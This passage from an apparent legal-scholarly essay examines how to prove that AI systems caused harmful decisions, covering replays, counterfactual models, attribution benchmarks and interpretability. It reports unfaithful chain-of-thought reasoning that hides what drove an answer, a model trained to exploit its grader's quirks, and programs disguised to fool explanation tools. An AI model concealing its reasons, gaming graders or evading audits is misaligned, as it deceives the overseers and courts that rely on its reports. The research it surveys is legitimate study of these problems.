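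In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had been trained to use AI. Each physician worked through six cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, while the group that received only correct recommendations scored 85%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The experiment compares a faulty AI with a working one, which is the right baseline for a claim that a product was defective. It also shows that training alone does not prove that a company's reviewers were independent.

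Reviewers may also be less likely to reject an AI's wrong suggestions when disagreeing takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants who had to correct any AI error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An insurer that makes physicians write a justification only when they disagree with the software could have the same problem.

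*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult an AI while solving reasoning puzzles. In the first, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when the AI was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

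A claimant can use these experiments to show that a reviewer's signature does not rule out influence. The experiments cannot show that the AI influenced a particular decision, since the pathologists kept most of their correct judgements after receiving bad advice. If the burden of proof is reversed, general research is even less useful to the defendant, who would need similar tests of its own reviewers, using its own software and working under their normal targets.

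### SCHUFA and decisions that draw strongly on a score

European data protection law offers a way to get around some of these difficulties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

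In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited that argument. A German bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

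The judgment makes it harder for the maker of a score to avoid responsibility by pointing to a reviewer. It doesn't settle whether the scores caused the decisions, because officers may be reacting to the same unpaid debts that lowered the scores. The court relied on the German court's finding about how banks used the scores and did not define how much reliance is "strong".

An applicant who seeks compensation under the GDPR must prove a violation, damage and a causal link between them. A company responsible for the violation can escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Evidence that the officer in this case recorded a refusal before seeing the score would help SCHUFA much more than evidence that the bank's officers were free to disagree with the score.

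It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to software that affects only selection or timing. A European insurer's staff might use an estimate like nH Predict's to decide when to review a patient, while the physician who ends the coverage never sees it. A court would then have to decide whether the insurer "draws strongly" on the estimate.

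## Replaying the case and dividing causation among components

A company can run its software on a recorded case as often as it likes, whereas a physician who decides the same case again will remember the first decision. A replay can show what the AI would have produced if one thing had been different, which neither a randomised trial nor a reviewer's testimony can establish, but it doesn't show how the reviewer would have responded.

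### Three replays

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job. The employer's AI gives her application 41 points out of 100, nine short of a recommendation, and a recruiter rejects her. She sues the AI's maker for age discrimination. The maker could offer three replays:

| What the maker runs | What an unchanged score can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same application again | A passing fault or a later edit of the record | Whether the score was fair |
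| The application with her age changed to 35 | Her stated age as a but-for cause of the score | Other signs of her age |
| The application with another program in the AI's place | The difference between the two programs as a but-for cause | Whether both programs share a flaw |

Rerunning the application unchanged is the weakest test. An AI that marks down older applicants will do so every time, so a second score of 41 is no evidence that age had no effect.

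Changing the stated age is a more relevant test, but a biased AI can easily pass it. Suppose the AI ignores the age field and deducts a point for every year beyond ten since the applicant graduated. The woman graduated 36 years ago and loses 26 points. If the maker changes only her age, she still scores 41, and the maker can truthfully report that her stated age made no difference. If the maker also changes her graduation date to 13 years ago, she loses three points and scores 64.

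Someone therefore has to decide which details should change along with the age. A typical 35-year-old also has less experience, which might lower the score again. As with the controls in a regression, the choice depends on whether the claimant objects only to the AI's use of her age or also to its use of details that stand in for age. Changing too little can produce an impossible application, such as one from a 35-year-old who graduated before she was born. The contradiction, rather than the age, may then change the AI's score.

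A result can also stay the same because it is overdetermined. Suppose instead that the AI rejects anyone who seems to be over 50 and anyone without a certain licence, and the woman has no licence. Removing every sign of her age would not change the result. An analyst can test for this by adding a licence to the application and then varying the age. If the licensed application fails at age 58 and passes at 35, her age counts as a cause under NESS and under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, unless the program checked licences first and rejected her before checking her age. Such combinations are easy to test, so a defendant who faces one of the broader tests of causation has little excuse for changing only one thing at a time.

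The maker can also replace the AI with a baseline, such as a corrected version. If the corrected version also gives the woman 41 points, the recruiter would have seen the same screen, so there is no need to work out how the recruiter would have responded to a different one. That result would show, more conclusively than most other evidence could, that the defect made no difference to this decision, unless earlier faulty scores had changed how the recruiter read this one.

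If the corrected version gives her 64 points, the answer depends on what the recruiter would have done with that score. Nobody can repeat that decision under the same conditions, because the recruiter now knows about the lawsuit and may remember the application. The maker could show the file and the corrected score to ten other recruiters. If nine of them still reject her, a rejection was probably likely anyway, but none of them made the original decision, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

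### Why a language model may not repeat its answer

A simple scorecard always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. If "reject" has a probability of 60% and "interview" 40%, repeated runs will produce both. An operator can prevent this by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by reusing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers.

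Even then, the probabilities can shift slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer rounds each result to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a shift can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

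In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the way servers batch requests. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's conclusion that batch sizes vary unpredictably with the server's load. The recommendation about the woman's application could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

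*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that outputs still differed. More precise 32-bit arithmetic nearly removed the variation.

Operators can now avoid much of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab published code that makes the calculation independent of the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on it in SGLang, a program for running language models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls random sampling while the new code prevents numerical differences, so a replay of a model that samples at random needs both. The replay also needs the same model, hardware and software. Providers update and withdraw models,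 and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new processors, drivers and software libraries can change results.

These measures help most if the operator was already using them when the AI handled the case. If the maker adds them later, the replay will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the recruiter saw, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone altered the record.

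Without them, the maker can run each version of the application many times. Suppose the model recommends rejection in 600 of 1,000 runs with the real application, and in 400 of 1,000 when the analyst changes every sign of the woman's age. This amounts to a randomised trial on one application, and it leaves the same gap as the trial in Dane County. Given that the model recommended rejecting her, the probability that it would not have recommended rejecting a younger applicant could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

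### Holding the randomness fixed

One way to close this gap is to ask what the model would have produced from the changed application with the same random numbers. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a method for questions of this kind in medicine, and they compare such questions to the but-for test in malpractice cases. In their model, the output is the option with the largest value of

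log(probability) + g,

where g is a separate random number for each option. It equals −log(−log u), where u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Numbers calculated in this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and they make the formula select each option exactly as often as its probability requires.

For the woman's application, suppose the random numbers were 0.50 for "reject" and 0.20 for "interview":

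| | Total for "reject" | Total for "interview" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real application (60% reject) | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 | reject |
| Signs of age changed (40% reject) | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | interview |

With these random numbers, her age was a but-for cause of the recommendation. If the number for "reject" had been 1.50, the output would have been "reject" in both rows, and her age would not have been a but-for cause.

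*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) applies this method to whole texts. The software stores the state of the random number generator at every token and reuses it after someone changes a word. Reusing only the original seed could misalign the random numbers, because the model may restart from a text of a different length. In tests on two small models, the altered texts stayed closer to the originals than texts generated with new random numbers did.

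They also used the method to look for bias. A model generated descriptions of 114 fictional people, listing each person's sex, then details such as marital status and occupation, then income. The researchers switched each person's sex and had the model rewrite what followed. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men and stayed the same or rose for most of the women, although the original median incomes of the two groups were identical. The results varied more when the details between sex and income could change than when they were fixed. Choosing whether to let those details change is like choosing whether to change the woman's graduation date along with her age.

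If nobody recorded the random numbers, an analyst can draw many sets that would have produced the actual output and count how often the changed application gives a different output. In the example, that happens 33% of the time.

The same method can also simulate what happens outside the software, but then it depends on a model of the outside world, which can be wrong. To show this, Oberst and Sontag used 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to build a statistical model of the illness that left out blood sugar. The model predicted that a new treatment policy would have saved many patients who had died, but the policy was worse than the original treatment. In one case, it predicted that a patient would be discharged quickly if treatment stopped while their blood sugar was dangerously low. A company that replaces the missing recruiter with a statistical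 model takes the same risk.

### Different counterfactuals from the same probabilities

The main objection to this method is that the 33% depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and lists the more probable option first. With the real application, it outputs "reject" for any number below 0.6. With the changed application, it outputs "interview" for any number below 0.6, because that is now the more probable option. Every draw that led to a rejection would now lead to an interview, so the probability that her age made the difference would be 100%.

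Both programs recommend rejection in 60% of runs with the real application and 40% with the changed one, so no number of ordinary runs can distinguish them. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this and defend their model with a property called counterfactual stability, under which the output can switch to another option only if that option has become more probable relative to the original one. They prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two options. In the woman's case, the Gumbel-max model therefore gives the lowest figure that the two rates allow, which favors the defendant.

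Critics question whether stability is a good enough reason. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) argues that stability needs support from knowledge of the subject and can permit results it should exclude, such as a patient doing worse under a better treatment. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) objects that the Gumbel-max model adds constraints that nobody has justified. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proposes choosing the model that makes estimates least variable. Low variability may be useful to an engineer, but it is not evidence of what would have happened. Considering every compatible model avoids having to choose one, but *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the resulting range is often as wide as 0 to 100%.

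The objection is weaker for software than for patients, because an expert can read the code and see how the program draws its tokens. If the operator also stored the random numbers, the replay gives a single answer with no further assumption. But that answer may depend on an incidental detail, such as the order in which the program lists its options, and a judge could reasonably doubt that liability should depend on this.

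### Shares of causation

When several components contribute to a harm, a defendant may argue that its own share was small. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a common way to calculate shares in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation. The analyst adds the components one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages each component's changes over every possible order.

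Suppose a bank's wrongful refusals depend on its AI and its reviewer as follows:

| AI | Reviewer | Probability of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| sound | careful | 10% |
| faulty | careful | 30% |
| sound | careless | 20% |
| faulty | careless | 80% |

Together, the two faults add 70 percentage points. If the AI's fault comes first, it adds 20 points, and if it comes second, it adds 60. The shares are

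AI: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (80 − 20)] = 40 points

reviewer: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (80 − 30)] = 30 points.

The reviewer's carelessness therefore accounts for 43% of the increase, but it was probably a cause of any particular wrongful refusal that occurred when the AI was faulty and the reviewer careless. When the AI was faulty, carelessness raised the probability of a wrongful refusal from 30% to 80%, so at least 50 of every 80 such refusals, or 63%, depended on it. By the same reasoning, at least 75% depended on the AI's fault. These figures can add up to more than 100% because a refusal can have two but-for causes.

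Shapley shares also don't distinguish joint pipelines from veto pipelines. If the AI and the reviewer both answer no, each gets a share of one half in either pipeline, although both are but-for causes in the joint pipeline and neither is in the veto pipeline. If an analyst describes the AI in the joint pipeline as two programs that both had to answer no, the reviewer's share falls from a half to a third. Even a share of zero doesn't prove that a component had no effect, since it may increase the risk in some combinations and reduce it in others. Shares are more useful after a court has found causation, for example when a company that has paid a patient in full seeks part of the money from a hospital.

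Faults in real software can also combine. *VERSE* (2026) replayed 297 successful runs by AI agents with a single fault inserted each time, for 3,868 tests in all. The fault turned success into failure in 35.7% of the tests, so finding a fault in a component does not show that the fault caused the failure. With two faults inserted at once, 81.0% of the runs failed. If each fault had acted independently at the average rate, only about 59% would have failed. Some pairs therefore probably did more damage together than their separate effects would predict, unless the paired faults were unusually harmful on their own.

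In 2024, Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed measuring agent-specific effects, which trace how an effect travels instead of dividing its size. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through the responses of a chosen person or program. In the earlier nursing example, an estimate of 16 days instead of 21 led a coordinator to bring forward a review, and the patient lost five days of care. To isolate the coordinator's part, the analyst supposes that the coordinator acts as if the estimate were 16 days while everyone else has the 21-day estimate. The patient still loses five days because the physician never sees the estimate, so the whole effect passes through the coordinator.

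This addresses the defence that a person made the decision, because it measures how much of the software's effect came through that person. But it requires knowing how the coordinator would have responded to a different estimate. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how to use Gumbel-max models to answer such questions when several agents act, so the objections to those models apply here too.

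### Automated failure attribution

Some AI systems consist of several agents, each a language model with its own role, that pass work to one another. When such a system fails, developers need to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models can identify both from the logs.

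The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer difficult research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each failure's log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, which the experts applied by judgement, without rerunning the systems. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

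On average, the best method for naming the right agent was correct 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A different method was best at naming the right step, averaging 14.2% compared with about 12% for guessing.

Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use information from earlier ones. A language model then traces how suspected errors spread and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. With its best underlying model, DeFA identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7%, compared with 62.5% and 17.9% when the same model is given the whole log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracy of 50% for automatically designed systems but only 33% for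 a hand-built system with longer logs. Its "counterfactual verification" is also a language model's judgement rather than a replay.

Reported figures are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Deng and colleagues report 85.4% for agents and 80.3% for steps on part of it, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.4% for steps. But ReCast finds the right step in only 33% to 45% of the original Who&When cases. The failures in Who&When Pro were made by inserting an error into each run, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that the insertion can leave traces. In two of the systems, a simple program that scored each step without comparing it to the others found 95% to 100% of the errors.

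In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on this data scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they added reasoning after the error. Models without such training lost at most nine points. The audit therefore raises more concern about ReCast, which learned from Who&When Pro's labels, than about DeFA, which did not.

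Better records help more than replays do. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with full records of each agent's inputs and outputs. Their best method for reading logs found the step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases with these records, but in only 17% without the inputs and the descriptions of the system. Letting the method rerun the system from suspicious points raised its success rate only from 30% to 33%.

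Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. If an AI misses a tumour and a radiologist who should have noticed it doesn't, the radiologist is responsible under their definition. Under Who&When's rule, the AI is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the patient. A defendant could therefore change who is held responsible by choosing the definition.

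Few of these benchmarks include people among the possible causes. *POIROT* (2026) is an exception. Its seven candidates include AI agents, hardware and a parent who presses a medical team to exceed the permitted number of sessions. Several candidates can be at fault at once, which gives 128 possible answers.

### Turning accuracy into a detection rate

Suppose a company runs such a tool on the log of a harmful decision, and the tool names a component other than the company's AI. How much this proves depends on the detection rate, here the chance that the tool would have named the AI if the AI had been responsible. If the tool is equally accurate for every component, its accuracy is its detection rate. The formula for empty searches then gives the probability that the AI was responsible after all:

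| Accuracy on the benchmark | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% (best for steps, 2025) | 46% | 77% |
| 52.7% (DeFA for steps, Who&When) | 32% | 65% |
| 72.3% (DeFA for agents, Who&When) | 22% | 53% |
| 85.4% (DeFA for agents, Who&When Pro) | 13% | 37% |

False alarms would raise these figures. If the AI and one other component are the only candidates and the tool is 72.3% accurate, the 22% rises to 28% and the 53% to 61%.

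A bigger problem is that most of these tools can select only one cause. If the AI and a reviewer were both but-for causes, even an otherwise perfect tool would leave one of them out. If it chose between them at random, it would identify the AI in 50% of such cases.

The company could measure the detection rate by planting faults in its own AI, but Xu and Gao's results show that planted faults can leave traces that reveal them.

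### How replays fare under each burden

If the 58-year-old applicant has to prove causation, a replay that raises her score from 41 to 64 is only part of the proof. She also has to show that the recruiter would have responded to the higher score. In a screening pipeline, where the AI rejects people by itself, the replay alone could prove causation. But she can't run it without access to the software, which courts don't always grant. The patients suing UnitedHealth, for example, did not get nH Predict's source code or data.

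If the maker has to disprove causation, its best evidence is a replay in which a corrected version of the system produces exactly the same output for her application. That could satisfy even a court that requires near certainty, as long as the claim concerns the defect and the court applies the but-for test. The replay proves little if the comparison is instead with what a recruiter would have done without any AI.

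In the language model example, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Because that range includes 50%, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. If the maker assumes a Gumbel-max model, it can put the probability at 33% and win under either burden, so a court should ask whether the software draws its tokens that way.

If other evidence puts the probability that the AI was responsible at 80%, a defendant with the burden of proof still loses when a tool with DeFA's 72.3% accuracy identifies another component as the cause.

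## Looking inside the model

A replay tests only the details the analyst thought to change. If the AI can infer an applicant's race from their name, college and writing style, changing the name alone would miss the other two. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its outputs, could in principle find all three.

A defendant needs research into the model's internals to show that race, or a suspected fault, did not influence a particular output. Showing that it did is much easier. If an expert finds a pathway inside the model that carries information about race to the decision, race could have influenced the decision. If blocking that pathway changes the decision, race probably made a difference. But if the expert finds no pathway, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method detects pathways that do exist.

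A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in many successive layers until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The company that runs the model can record all of these numbers, but searching them is difficult because nobody assigned them meanings and a single number often plays a part in many unrelated calculations.

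### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each detail of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A popular method called LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs the AI on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley's method to divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the details of the application. A vendor could show a court a chart that lists age's contribution as zero.

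SHAP can give a detail a contribution of zero even when the AI used it. Suppose an AI deducts one point for every year of an applicant's age, and the average applicant is 45. SHAP gives a 45-year-old's age a contribution of zero, because the deduction equals the average deduction. The same applicant would have scored ten points more at 35.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects SHAP and any other method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference from a baseline, and a detail that doesn't interact with others must get the contribution it would have alone. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical attributions for an applicant even though one responds strongly to small changes in age and the other doesn't respond at all. Without further assumptions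 about the model, these attributions aren't guaranteed to detect influence better than guessing would. The guaranteed detection rate is then no higher than the false alarm rate, and a contribution of zero doesn't change the probability that a detail had influence.

That is a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They cite researchers who concluded from Shapley values near zero that some entry rules for clinical trials had no effect on the results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some input features are correlated, as age and graduation date are. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times with altered inputs can work better than attribution, and a defendant would need replays to do this.

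A dishonest vendor can also produce a reassuring chart on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built programs that decided purely by race or, for a set of German loan records, purely by sex. They then disguised the programs so that the explanations pointed to an irrelevant detail instead:

| Data | LIME named the irrelevant detail first | SHAP no longer named race or sex first |
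|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Crime in American communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The disguised programs made the same decisions as the originals every time in the LIME tests and 75% to 91% of the time in the SHAP tests. The attack works because both methods analyse a program using its answers to artificial cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a court would do better to let an independent expert read the code and run the program on real applications.

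### Probes

A probe is a small program trained to predict a fact, such as an applicant's race, from a model's activations. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about race. A defendant might argue that a failed probe proves the activations contain no such information, so the model could not have used it.

Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. They can miss information that the model stores in another form:

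| First activation | Second activation | Applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | A |
| −1 | −1 | A |
| +1 | −1 | B |
| −1 | +1 | B |

If the four rows are equally common, each activation averages zero in both groups, and a standard linear probe does no better than chance. A later layer could still compute the group from whether the two signs match. Some methods edit activations so that no linear probe can recover a particular fact, but the edited model may still encode the fact in a nonlinear form like this one.

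A more flexible probe would catch this pattern and miss others. It might also infer the applicant's race from the name, using a connection the model never makes. Even a successful probe shows only that the information was available. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found more demographic differences in models' internal estimates of users' expertise than in their answers. Some of those differences may never affect an answer, or may do so only in untested situations.

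### Ablation and backup components

Ablation more directly tests what a model uses to produce its output, by switching off part of the model to see whether the output changes. A related method, activation patching, replaces a component's activations with those from another run. For example, an expert could run the AI on the same application with two different names and copy one component's activations from the second run into the first.

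If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may still have contributed to the original output, because other components may have compensated for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component that directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct word. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one of a model's attention layers, which move information between words, another layer's effect increased.

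Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components are held in reserve. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 52 acted as counterweights that constantly opposed the main signal. As the researchers weakened the signal, the counterweights opposed it less, roughly in proportion. On either account, removing one component can make it look less important than it was.

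Backup components create the same problem as the veto pipeline, in which either the AI or the reviewer could refuse a loan alone. Suppose two components inside a hiring model both respond to an applicant's race. The expert can neutralise one of them in the real run, or insert its activations into a comparison run in which the applicant has a different race and the model recommends an interview:

| How the components combine | One neutralised in the real run | One inserted into the comparison run |
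|---|---|---|
| Both are needed for a rejection | interview | interview |
| Either is enough for a rejection | rejection | rejection |

If either of two components is enough to produce the output, neutralising one changes nothing, and an expert who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it played no part. Inserting that component into the comparison run shows its effect. If both components are needed, inserting one changes nothing, and only neutralising one shows its effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of test to tell these cases apart. A defendant who reports only one kind has left out an obvious check.

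Testing every combination of a model's parts is impractical. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the small model Gemma-2-2B has 234 large components and 239,616 neurons of one type. There are therefore about 27,000 pairs of components and 29 billion pairs of neurons, plus all larger groups. Results from one kind of prompt also may not apply to another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the circuits (sets of connected components) it identified for differently worded versions of the same task. An expert who studied standard test prompts may therefore have examined the wrong components for the claimant's application.

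A model with a part removed is also the wrong baseline for a claim about faulty training, because a properly trained model might have learned to perform the same function in a different part.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps some of the steps a model takes between a prompt and an output. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, researchers first train a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output.

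*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led to "Austin". They checked this in the original model by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt they studied had several such parallel pathways, so ruling out one pathway does little to rule out influence.

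The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. If it detected the influence of race at that same rate, a graph with no sign of race would lower the probability that race had an influence from 50% only to 43%. In a study of rhyming poems, the researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the cases. In the rest, either the model had not planned the rhyme or the substitute model lacked the right features, and the researchers could not tell which. Similarly, if a defendant's graph contains no feature for race, the model may not have used race, or the substitute model may lack a feature for it.

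The graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these. A completeness score measures how much of the influence in a graph runs through readable features rather than error nodes. The score is rising slowly. A new design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved it by 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a simpler design with the same number of features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that similar features left 6% to 53% of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

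Even a small unexplained remainder can matter. If an applicant scores 49 and needs 50, an influence worth one point decides the case. Lindsey and colleagues found a weak pathway with a decisive effect in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed quirks in the system that graded its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak pathway from the quirk features and stronger ones from ordinary cooking features. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the quirk features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

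### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company might offer this text as evidence that its AI rejected a job applicant for lack of experience and never considered race. The text supports this claim only if it is faithful, meaning it reports what produced the output.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that the user thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The share of these cases in which it does is the rate at which reading the reasoning detects the hint's influence.

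*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 a team led by Yanda Chen at Anthropic found that the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so a court would need the rate for the particular model. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and on average the reasoning mentioned hints about the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. Keyword searches found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a company that kept only the final answers would have much weaker evidence.

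Such rates also depend on the classification method. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The hints in these tests were part of the question, whereas a hiring system may obtain a CV or an email through a separate tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and examined answers that followed those preferences. In every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow them when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less informative when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails, much as it might infer race from a CV. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning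 did not reliably help.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. Some of the evidence was that models justified the same answer to two logically contradictory questions.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several of these methods on hiring discrimination. They gave language models real CVs under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

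With simple prompts, the interview rates were almost equal. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the racial gap for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when these models reasoned first, but reappeared when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

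All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description. The likely claimants would therefore be White or male applicants, whom American employment law also protects. A vendor that had tested the same models with simple prompts could truthfully have reported almost no bias. Its tests would have missed the bias because they left out details that employers would normally include.

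The researchers then looked for race and gender inside four models with published weights. They averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that separates the groups. If v is the model's list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the groups, the edited activations are

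v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v extends along the direction. Suppose one group averages 5 along it and the other averages 1. The edit moves every applicant to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction alone. The researchers applied it in every layer and at every token.

The racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios rather than from these CVs. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. These results are good evidence that the directions carried much of the bias. Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried another method on smaller models, but it removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly across different prompts.

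A company could replay the decision with the edit applied. If a White applicant is still rejected, race as represented by that direction was probably not a but-for cause of the AI's output. But the model might also represent race in a form that the edit misses, or race and another factor might each have been enough to cause the rejection. If the edit turns the rejection into an interview, the change could instead be a side effect of the edit. The edit lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points and the other models' scores by about 1 point or less. The expert could check for side effects by making edits of the same size in random directions and counting how often they change the decision.

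The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications. The researchers also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of the reasoning acknowledged a demographic factor. This suggests that checking the reasoning would detect the bias in probably fewer than 5% of such cases.

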